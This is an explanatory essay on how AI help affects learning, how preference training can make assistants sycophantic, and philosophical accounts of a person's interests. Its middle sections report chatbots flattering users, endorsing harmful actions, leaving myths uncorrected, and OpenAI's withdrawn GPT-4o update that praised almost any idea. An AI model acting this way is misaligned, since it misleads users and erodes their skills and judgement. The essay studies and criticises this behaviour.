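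Beginners are the most likely to fail when they try to solve problems on their own. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that students new to a kind of algebra problem did better on similar problems after studying worked examples than after solving more problems themselves. Later research found that this advantage shrinks, and can reverse, as people gain skill. If the statistics student has never calculated a standard deviation, it is sensible to ask for a worked solution first. After ten such problems, the student would probably learn more by trying the next one alone.

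## Do people learn less from the AI help they ask for?

Students can ask an AI assistant for a tenth worked solution as easily as for the first. However many they ask for, their practice work will look good, since it reflects what they and the assistant can do together. To measure what students can do alone, researchers use an *unaided test*, which students take without the assistant. Practice scores and unaided scores can move in opposite directions.

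*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found this among nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four maths sessions in autumn 2023, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems, and everyone then took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The researchers varied only the practice. Some classes had just their books and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot, much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest used a tutor built on the same model and told to give hints but never the full answer. Its instructions also included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

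Students with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than students who had only books and notes, and those with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. On the exam, the plain-chatbot students scored 17 per cent lower than the students without AI, and the tutor students scored about the same. The students without AI averaged only 32 out of 100 on the exam, so the plain chatbot lowered scores by about five marks, an effect size of 0.19.

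### Asking for the answer

Students with the plain chatbot mostly pasted in the question or asked for the answer. The answer they got was often wrong, because the chatbot solved the practice problems correctly only 51 per cent of the time. Bastani and colleagues checked whether these errors explained the lower exam scores, but found no clear sign that faulty reasoning on a practice problem hurt students on the matching exam problem. They concluded that students were copying answers without learning the method.

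If so, a more accurate assistant could do the same harm, but the data don't settle this. For problems that the chatbot always got right, the researchers' figures imply a loss of 3.5 marks out of 100, and that estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no loss.

The students misjudged what the help had done for them. Those with the plain chatbot judged their learning and exam performance no lower than students without AI judged theirs. Those with the tutor believed they had done better, although they hadn't. Like the Harvard students who felt they learned more from lectures, they seem to have been wrong about what helped them learn.

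However, asking for answers earned the students marks, because the practice problems counted towards their grades, as the exam did. A student who cared more about the grade than the maths may have had little reason to do anything else.

### Giving up sooner

People who get answers from an assistant miss practice, and they may also become less willing to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three online experiments with 1,222 people. In two of them, participants worked through fraction problems, some with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each solution, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the assistant disappeared without warning, and participants had to solve three more alone. The third experiment used the same design with reading comprehension.

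Participants could skip any problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay didn't depend on the score, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The figures below are for the last three problems, which nobody had help with.

| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
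| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could solve three by copying its answers. As a result, the researchers excluded 41 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand with a test taken without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

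The reading result probably reflects effort more than learning. Answering five questions with an assistant is unlikely to change how well an adult reads. People may have been annoyed to lose the help or, as Liu and colleagues suggest, may have come to expect answers within seconds. Nobody retested them the next day, so the effect could have been brief.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin studied a skill closer to people's work. They had 52 programmers complete a task with an unfamiliar code library, and gave some of them an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz without AI. Those who had been given the assistant averaged 50 per cent, and the others 67 per cent. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average. Programmers who had it do the coding worked somewhat faster but learned less about the library, while those who used it to understand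 the code tended to learn more.

Liu and colleagues found a similar difference in their second experiment. Of the participants with AI, 61 per cent said they had mainly used it to get answers, and this group solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had started with similar scores, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

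Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, tried to make such comparisons fairer by pairing each participant who used an AI with one who had started at a similar level and never used it. The 132 participants put six objects in order from a set of clues, and some could ask the AI to reveal part of the order for a small deduction in points. Those who asked for help on more than 40 per cent of the puzzles later placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly on their own, compared with 4.99 for their matches. Lighter users did no worse than their matches. Matching on early scores can't rule out that heavy users would have improved more slowly anyway.

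### Chess players who knew better

An experiment with chess players avoids this problem because it randomly assigned who could ask for help. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani trained more than 200 chess-club members for 12 weeks on a custom app. According to the researchers' page about the app, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, both groups received the same automatic help. The app alerted players when a position contained an especially good move, without revealing it, and gave feedback after they moved. Only one group also had a button that showed the best move.

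Players without the button improved by 64 per cent and players with it by 30 per cent, so adding the button to a system that was working well cut progress by more than half. The gap was still there weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Every player had some AI help, so the experiment can't show whether the button was worse than having no AI.

*How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers, reports that players asked the AI for about five moves per game in the first week and 11 by the last. Asking harmed learning when the position was difficult but within the player's reach, which is where difficulty is most likely to help people learn. Asking about very easy or very hard positions made little difference.

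Players with the button also completed 24 per cent fewer training games, and many said that using it made training feel less rewarding. The button they kept choosing to use seems to have made them practise less, whereas the previous section suggested that a tutor might grant requests to keep a learner from quitting.

Unlike the Turkish students, these players recognised that they would learn less if they used the button too much, as they told the researchers in interviews after the training. One pointed out that the button wouldn't help in later games against people. Their requests are a clear example of a preference that goes against one's own judgement. Telling them that the button was bad for their chess would have told them little they didn't know. However, some may have realised it only by the end, and the published accounts don't include how many players felt this way.

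Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the experiment lost less from having the button, but stronger players didn't, so being good at chess evidently didn't make the button easier to resist.

The temptation to use AI may harm even people who resist it. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which having AI available can leave a junior researcher worse off even if they never use it, because self-control takes effort. In the model, AI can also lead the researcher to learn more, so the model doesn't imply that taking the tool away is always better.

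People may also ask for help at the wrong moments. Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* analysed 52,000 players on an online chess platform. Players were far more likely to ask for AI feedback after doing well than after doing badly, but they played better after feedback on failures and worse after feedback on successes. The feedback was not randomly assigned, so other differences between those situations could account for some of this.

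### Students who learned more with AI

Other experiments have found that people learn more, and enjoy learning more, with an ordinary chatbot. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. In half the computer rooms, students were allowed to use AI and were given a ChatGPT account with no special instructions. All the students then took a short unaided test. A week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

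Students who had been allowed AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on both tests. On the later test, they scored about five percentage points above the other students' average of 49.5 per cent. Their second essays were also clearer and more relevant to the question, though the improvement in overall quality was too uncertain to rely on. They rated their enjoyment of the task at about 5.9 out of 10, compared with 5.2 for students without AI.

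Cheating may have inflated the first result. Students who had been allowed to use AI were more likely to break the rules on the test immediately afterwards, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to a third of those students' advantage on the test.

The students with AI also judged its effect fairly accurately. They estimated that it had raised their score on the later test by about four percentage points, close to the actual five. Students without AI thought it would have raised theirs by 25 percentage points.

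In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025), Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 students in Berlin 25 minutes with an economics textbook. Some could question an AI tutor throughout, some only after ten minutes of reading, and some not at all. Students with access throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those without AI. Those who had to wait scored 0.13 higher, a difference that could be chance. The researchers had predicted that making students read first would work better than giving them free access. The evidence that free access beat the delay is weaker, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time if the two worked equally well.

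The benefits went mainly to students who knew less at the start and those who reported procrastinating less. The procrastination result fits the chess experiment, where the problem was self-control. But at Middlebury, students with the lowest grades gained almost nothing, so it isn't clear that free access helps the people who need it most.

In a Harvard experiment reported by KQED, students using an AI tutor in their rooms learned more than twice as much as they did in their usual physics class, in less time, and felt more engaged. The usual class already used active teaching, so this is good evidence that effective help can be enjoyable. But it is weak evidence about general-purpose chatbots, because the researchers had built the tutor for teaching.

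Contractor and Reyes also pooled results from 13 other randomised experiments that gave people AI while they learned and then tested them without it. The average effect was a positive 0.18 standard deviations. But that average covers both ordinary chatbots and tutors designed to make students think, so it doesn't show what happens when people get whatever help they ask for.

Most of these experiments tested people within the hour. Contractor and Reyes found two others that tested people a day or a week later, and both favoured AI. But Dolan (2026) describes an experiment by Barcaui (2025) in which students who relied on AI to study new material remembered less of it weeks later.

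### What seems to decide the result

The experiments differ in what the AI could do for people during practice and in whether the test later required people to do it themselves.

| Experiment | What the AI could do during practice | What people later did alone | Effect of AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Solve the problems | Solved similar problems | −0.19 |
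| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Give hints | Solved similar problems | About 0 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Solve the problems | Solved similar problems | −0.19 |
| Fischer and colleagues, free access | Explain a textbook | Answered questions on the text | +0.34 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explain a topic or draft an essay | Answered questions on the topic | +0.27 |

People learned less when the AI could do the task they would later have to do themselves. The Berlin students had nothing to hand in, so they had no work to pass on to the tutor. Middlebury students could have ChatGPT write the essay, but they were tested on the topic rather than on writing. Those with AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching, which probably helped them answer the questions.

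The statistics student could ask an assistant why the standard deviation squares each distance from the average, which is like asking for an explanation of the textbook. The student could also ask for the standard deviation of a column of figures, but then the assistant does the calculation that the student will have to do in the exam.

Contractor and Reyes looked for this difference in their students' chat logs. About half of those who used AI had it help with the work, mostly by explaining things, and about a third had it do the work. A week later, the first group's advantage on the test was 0.29 standard deviations and the second group's was 0.19. These figures are too close and too uncertain to show that one approach taught more. The essays differed more clearly. Students who had AI do the work wrote much better essays while they had it, but a week later their essays were no better than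 those of students who never did.

The Turkish tutor and the chess button provide the strongest evidence that it matters who does the thinking, because the researchers assigned both at random. But the tutor differed from the plain chatbot in two ways, since it gave hints and also had the correct solutions. Less help isn't always better, either. In the puzzle experiment, people who could reveal the place of one object did somewhat worse afterwards than people without AI, while those who could reveal three did about as well as people without AI. Revealing where an object goes doesn't show people how to work it out, however few objects they reveal.

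Learning also depends on how students use the time AI saves. The Middlebury students had a fixed period and little else to do, so they spent any time saved on more studying. At home they might have stopped early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) in which AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results. The exam losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it.

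An unaided test is a good measure of someone's interests only if they will need to manage without the assistant. The statistics student will have to do that in the exam, but the person in the first section who wanted code to sort their photographs won't, so failing a programming test wouldn't mean they were wrong to ask for the code.

Many skills fall between these cases. Bastani and colleagues compare AI to autopilot, which US regulators have advised pilots to use less so that they can still fly when it fails. This argument gets weaker as assistants become more reliable, but someone who never learned the skill may not notice when the assistant is wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that people also need some skills to learn others. A calculator can handle fractions, but a pupil who doesn't understand them will struggle with algebra.

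Someone who expects always to have an assistant may care more about how well they do with it than without it. Few of these experiments measured performance with help over time, but the chess experiment did. Players with the button did better in training games at first, but according to INSEAD Knowledge, the players without it had caught up by the end, even though the others could still use the button.

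## What happens when assistants are trained on what users approve of?

The chess players chose to press the button that held them back. But an assistant also has habits that nobody in the conversation asked for, such as how readily it gives a full solution or takes the user's side in a quarrel. Many of these habits come from *preference training*, in which a developer trains a model to produce answers that people rate more highly. If people tend to rate easy or flattering answers highly, the training can lead the assistant to give such answers even to users who have never rated anything.

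### From ratings to rewards

A developer starts with a model that can already write sensible answers. The model writes two answers to the same request, such as "What does a standard deviation tell me?" One might be a polished explanation with a worked example, while the other might first ask the user to guess which of two columns of figures is more spread out. A person picks the answer they prefer, and the developer collects many thousands of these choices.

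People can't judge every answer the model writes during training, so the developer trains a second model, called a *reward model* or preference model, to predict what they would choose. It gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here "exp" means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of winning. An answer that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

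Finally, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. The reward model has learned only from the kinds of answer that people rated, so it may give high scores to strange text that nobody would like. With the usual form of penalty, the best trade-off makes the chance of each answer proportional to:

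(original chance) × exp(r / penalty weight)

A low penalty weight lets the assistant chase small differences in reward.

Ratings are rarely the only influence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and agreement with the company's published rules among the things it rewards, along with whether users like the answer. Developers also train on examples that AI models write from such rules, but human feedback still plays a central part, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) in *Who's in Charge?*

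### How a small bias becomes a habit

Suppose an assistant can teach statistics only by giving a smooth, lecture-like explanation or by making the user attempt each step. Suppose also that people rate the lecture-like explanation 0.56 standard deviations higher. Students felt they learned more from the Harvard lectures than from the active classes by the same margin, although the active classes taught them more.

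If the ratings are independent and follow a bell curve, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The lecture-like answer's lead of 0.56 is then 0.40 standard deviations, so that answer wins about 65 per cent of comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this win rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.64.

If the model gives each kind of answer half the time before preference training, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a lecture-like answer by exp(0.64 / 0.1), or about 600. The model then gives the lecture-like answer more than 99 per cent of the time.

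| Penalty weight | Lecture-like answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

Training amplifies the modest bias because it maximizes reward rather than matching the proportions in which people chose. Similarly, someone betting on a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time does best by betting on heads every time. The answer that makes users try each step won 35 per cent of the comparisons, but after training users would hardly ever see it unless they asked.

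Real answers differ in more than two ways, and developers often stop training well short of the best trade-off. Preferences for accuracy and relevance, which usually serve the user well, can also counteract a preference for smooth explanations. The example therefore doesn't let us predict how any real assistant will behave, but it shows how training could turn a weak preference into a strong habit.

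The calculation also doesn't depend on what the user learns. The people who compare answers aren't usually tested afterwards, and the reward model wouldn't receive their scores if they were.

### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as seeking human approval by exploiting quirks in the people who judge the model instead of giving better answers.

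Sycophancy is easiest to measure on questions with right or wrong answers, but people also ask for advice on their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models from 2024 and 2025 endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The requests for advice consisted of 3,027 general questions, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

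Their headline result is that the models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". Stanford University (2026) explains that this figure covers the general questions and the Reddit posts together. The 49 almost certainly means percentage points. People endorsed the user in 39 per cent of the general questions and in none of the Reddit posts, and the models' figures were 48 and 51 higher. A percentage increase can't be calculated from zero, so these must be differences in percentage points. The models therefore endorsed the user in about 87 per cent of the general questions, rather than the 58 per cent that a 48 per cent increase would give.

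The Reddit comparison exaggerates the difference between models and people. The researchers picked only posts where the forum had condemned the user, so a model could differ from the forum only by being kinder. The general questions avoid this problem, and the gap there was nearly as large. However, the human answers were popular Reddit replies and responses from professional advice columnists, which may be blunter than a friend's.

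On the harmful statements, the models had an endorsement rate of 47 per cent, counting only answers that endorsed or rejected the action. For a typical model, only about 1,400 of the 6,560 answers did either, which suggests that it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the harmful actions overall.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of such agreement. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either agreeable or not.

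After an agreeable reply, people rated themselves as more in the right by one to two points on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.5 to 1.3 points less willing to apologise or make amends. Both effects were smallest in the conversations about real conflicts. The effects did not clearly differ between warm and neutral replies, or between replies described as coming from an AI and from a person. Agreement had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective.

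Participants still trusted the agreeable model more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which covers two of the three experiments. Training an assistant on those ratings would make it more agreeable.

It is less certain that the agreeable advice harmed the people who discussed real conflicts. Nobody checked who had been in the right, and some of them may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, and did not follow up to see whether any relationship suffered. But the agreeable model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, and someone deciding whether to apologise needs to consider that point of view, even if they decide against apologising.

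The result of preference training could also depend on what developers ask people to rate. Suppose people liked an agreeable chatbot more but felt they learned more from one that challenged them. Developers would then reward the challenging chatbot if they asked which one had taught people more, instead of which one they liked. Asking about learning might not help in a physics lesson, though, since the Harvard students were wrong about which class had taught them more.

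### What people approve of in real conversations

In experiments, researchers choose the topic, but Sharma and colleagues, a team led by Anthropic researchers, looked for problems in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. Software flagged conversations that could lead users to believe something false, hand over their moral judgements, or act against their own values. In one common pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and the assistant wrote each message word for word, sometimes with instructions on when to send it. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

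The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Users may have liked having their decisions made for them, or people who bring personal troubles to an assistant may be more grateful whatever it answers. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

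Ratings were well below average when there were signs that the user had acted on what the assistant said and regretted it, such as saying "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. But ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they hadn't noticed it was false. Developers can learn about harm from a thumbs-down only if the user has recognised the harm by the time they rate.

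Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model would favour this kind of answer. They wrote 360 requests designed to lead an assistant to take over, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and kept the answer the preference model scored highest. Picking the best of many answers is a quick way to see what training with a preference model would encourage. Selecting answers this way did not change the rate of such answers much.

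That result is better than the thumbs-up data would suggest. If the preference model had rated these answers highly, as users apparently do, choosing the best of 32 should have made them more common. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so choosing carefully what to reward may prevent some of the drift in the statistics illustration. But the preference model did not reduce the problem either, and the AI grader that classified the answers was sometimes inconsistent.

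### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic than the company had intended. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes uncritical praise for virtually any idea. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it started restoring the previous version.

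The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, though each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The episode therefore can't show what the ratings would have done alone. OpenAI also defends the ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

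OpenAI's tests before the launch relied partly on the same kind of approval. A few users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model based on the more favourable results. It later called this the wrong decision.

Users had approved of the model in the trial, but complaints were widespread within days of its release. People may enjoy one flattering answer and notice the pattern only after several, or when they hear that the model also called a friend's business plan brilliant. If so, many users did prefer a model that wasn't sycophantic, but ratings of single answers were a poor way to detect that preference.

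OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back future models with behaviour problems, even if users in trials liked the models. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also included plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. That choice helps people who dislike flattery but does little for those who would pick the flattering personality.

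Personalisation may also make assistants more sycophantic. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored a user's political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation.

### Going along with a visual learner

An assistant can also be sycophantic by failing to correct a user's false belief. The chatbots that Richter and colleagues tested often did this unless the teacher's request told them to correct unsupported assumptions. Asking them instead to base the answer on scientific evidence helped much less, and they still left a learning myth uncorrected in 36 to 64 per cent of answers, depending on the chatbot. A teacher who asks for evidence-based activities for visual learners may therefore get a well-referenced list without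 being told that the idea of visual learners is a myth.

Richter and colleagues did not study how the chatbots had been trained, so preference training is only one possible cause. The models may simply have answered the question they were asked. But ratings could plausibly contribute. Most teachers believe that matching works, and a teacher who believes it will probably prefer a list of useful activities to an answer that starts by correcting them. Even if that teacher doesn't enjoy flattery, their rating would reward the wrong answer because they share the mistake.

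Research on topics other than learning styles found the same weakness. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that models endorsed fewer myths than people did, but users could sway the models by how they phrased a question. In *Check My Work?* (2025), which simulated students asking for help, GPT-4.1 switched to an answer the student had suggested on 6 per cent of questions. Switching does little harm when the student is right, so students who know less are at greater risk.

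Some tests count going along with the user as success. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark that scores assistants on how well they remember and follow preferences. A user might mention disliking jazz, talk about other things, and later ask what to do in New Orleans. PrefEval has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, covering 20 topics, including learning styles. Each pair comes in three versions, which vary in whether the user states the preference outright or reveals it indirectly.

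The researchers chose questions where a generic answer would probably go against the user's preference. Unless they were reminded of the preference, most of the models tested followed it less than 10 per cent of the time after ten exchanges about other things. These models date from 2024 and mostly failed by losing track of what the user had said, which is plainly a fault when the preference concerns jazz or a dietary restriction.

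The scoring makes less sense for the statistics student who asks to learn only with diagrams. If the student later asks how to prepare for the exam, the assistant could mention the diagrams, explain that the exam will require calculations, and recommend practising those as well. Under PrefEval's rules, an answer that offered only diagrams could pass, but one that acknowledges the preference and then goes against it counts as an "inconsistency violation", even if the advice is good.

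PrefEval tests memory, so it doesn't need to assess whether a preference is wise. That becomes a problem if developers use it as a target. Zhao and colleagues found that training models on PrefEval's examples made them follow preferences much better, but a model would not learn from those scores to treat a belief about learning differently from a dislike of jazz.

### Rewarding the long run

Denton and colleagues call the reliance on immediate ratings "alignment myopia". They argue that people judge an answer by what they notice at the time, such as relief or saved effort, while harms such as a lost skill build up over many conversations. Each answer can deserve its good rating even if the habit of relying on such answers is bad for the user. For example, the tenth worked solution is as clear as the first, so a rater who sees only the tenth has no reason to mark it down.

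Rewarding results over a longer period may not solve this problem, because social media and video companies have tried a version of that approach and still had trouble. According to Denton and colleagues, the companies first chose content by clicks and likes, then found that those signals often didn't match what users wanted in the longer term. Many moved to measures such as whether people kept coming back. But people also come back to things they find hard to stop using, so these measures can miss harms such as addiction or make them worse. An assistant trained for long-term satisfaction could have the same problem, since participants in the experiments on agreeable advice were more willing to return to the model that took their side.

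Some developers partly replace human ratings with written principles, but this would not solve the problem by itself. Denton and colleagues point out that these methods still mostly judge one answer at a time. Developers could write a principle that an assistant should encourage students to practice, but a judge who sees only one request for a solution can't tell whether it is the student's first or tenth.

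Measuring long-term effects directly is slow and expensive. Researchers have to follow people for months, and so much else in their lives changes in that time that it is hard to trace an effect to one habit of one model. By the time they publish, the developer has usually replaced the model. Asking people for ratings after they know how things turned out would help in some cases. The statistics student, for example, will have an exam mark. But someone who asks for advice about a quarrel with a friend may never find out whether different advice would have been better.

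Even with perfect measurements, a developer would have to decide what to reward, and one who stops relying on approval alone needs some other account of what is good for the user. Denton and colleagues don't want to replace people's immediate preferences with one fixed idea of a good life, because people and cultures disagree about what that is.

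## Is a person's interest anything more than what they want?

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit sorts philosophers' accounts of what is good for a person into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire theories, it is the life that best fulfils their desires. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Desire theorists disagree about whether to count the desires people actually have or those they would have if better informed, which makes four views to compare.

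### Pleasure

Hedonists think that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and that health, money and exam marks matter because of the pleasure they bring or the pain they prevent. Parfit points out that quenching a thirst, listening to music and solving a problem have no distinctive feeling in common. He suggests that they are all pleasant because people want the experience while they are having it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to confused euphoria. If preference decides which experiences are better, Freud chose the better state of mind.

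All versions of hedonism have trouble explaining how undiscovered deception can harm someone. Suppose an assistant tells an amateur novelist that every chapter is superb. The novelist badly wants an honest opinion, but dies happy without finding out that the praise was false. The lie never made the novelist's experience worse, so a hedonist can't count it as a harm.

A hedonist can reply that people recoil from this case because lies usually come out and hurt, and that this reaction is hard to set aside when imagining a lie that never does. Hedonists also ask whether knowledge would be good for someone who neither enjoyed nor wanted it, and many people would say it would not.

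### Actual desires

On the simplest desire theory, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want, whatever it is. Chris Heathwood (2005) defends this view in *The Problem of Defective Desires*. On this view, each fulfilled desire adds to a person's well-being in proportion to its strength, and each frustrated desire subtracts from it. A desire counts only if the person wants the thing for its own sake. Someone who turns on a CD player to hear a band benefits from hearing the band, but not from turning on the player.

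If pleasure is having experiences one wants, desire satisfactionism is close to hedonism. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood argues that the most plausible versions of the two are the same theory.

The obvious objection is that people often want things that are bad for them. A thirsty person may want to drink from a river without knowing that it is polluted. Heathwood replies that the drink would be good in itself but bad overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the desire to drink has a strength of 8 and the illness would frustrate other desires with a total strength of 50. Drinking then scores 8 − 50 = −42, while staying thirsty scores −8. The theory therefore implies that the person is better off not drinking, without appealing to what they would want if they knew about the pollution.

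Heathwood still thinks this simple theory is probably false, because of a different problem. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to be dying, strongly wanting the stranger to recover, and never learning that they did. It is hard to see how the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better.

### Informed desires

Other desire theorists base a person's interests on what that person would want if they knew more. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton asks us to imagine a person, A, and an improved version, A+, who reasons perfectly and knows everything about A's body, mind and circumstances. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want. This can differ from what A+ wants for themselves. For example, A+ has no use for a statistics lesson but might want A to have one.

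Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without realising it, and milk would make this worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. In Railton's account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts about his condition, and Lonnie-Plus's wishes reflect those facts.

Connie Rosati doubts that people have reason to care what such an adviser wants. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) gives the example of someone who hurts friends by freely pointing out their faults. The adviser must feel the friends' discomfort to understand it fully, but a person without empathy may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for them.

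Rosati also doubts that the adviser could exist. To compare a life attentive to other people with one oblivious to them, the adviser would have to appreciate each as the person living it would. Someone who could do that might no longer have a settled character on which to base a preference.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, likewise called the approach unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the argument on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways an adviser might learn what different lives are like. The adviser could live them one after another and remember them all, but the memories would change what the later lives feel like. Or the adviser could forget each life before starting the next, but then the judgements made after different lives may contradict one another.

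Norlin replies that these arguments work only against advisers who know everything. They might not work against an adviser who knew only as much as the person could take in. Sobel has also defended the basic idea of appealing to informed desires. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) compares it to cleansing your palate before testing which ice cream you like best. Cleansing helps you taste each flavour accurately, but your own liking still determines which is best for you.

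An assistant rarely needs the all-knowing adviser anyway. Comparing two ways to study this evening takes much less knowledge than comparing two lives.

### A list of goods

Parfit suggests that some things might be good for people whether or not they want them, such as knowledge, rational activity and the development of their abilities. Being deceived or manipulated might be bad for them in the same way. One reason to believe in such a list comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who describes a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Suppose the man knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics and still prefers the grass. Desire theorists seem to have to say that counting grass could be the best life for him. Heathwood accepts this. He thinks the man's life lacks excellence, but that stopping him would probably make him worse off.

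The main difficulty for list theories is explaining how something can benefit a person who will never care about it. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2014) finds this hard to believe. Parfit ends his appendix with a possible answer, though he doesn't commit to it. Perhaps knowledge is good for people only when they also strongly want it, and enjoyment only when they enjoy something worthwhile.

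### Where the theories agree

Suppose the statistics student, who has an exam in a month, asks an assistant for lecture-like explanations instead of exercises. Like the Harvard physics students, this student wrongly believes that lectures teach more. A retired learner on the same course makes the same request, but knows that exercises teach more and would rather enjoy statistics than master it.

| Theory | Better for the student with an exam | Better for the retired learner |
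|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Exercises, if a better mark brings more happiness than the exercises cost | Lectures |
| Actual desires | Exercises, because the student wants lectures mainly as a way to learn | Lectures |
| Informed desires | Exercises, because the student would choose them after learning the facts | Lectures, because the learner already knows the facts |
| List of goods | Exercises, because knowledge and ability are on the list | Possibly exercises, for the same reason |

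The theories lead to the same advice for the student because the student wants to learn and is wrong only about how. People who disagree about the man counting grass could still agree about this student. The pleasure theory is the most likely exception, since a month of frustrating exercises may not be worth it if the exam will make little difference to the student's later happiness. On the desire theories too, a strong enough wish to avoid frustration could outweigh the wish to learn. The assistant therefore needs to find out how much the exam matters to the student, but it doesn't need to know which theory is true.

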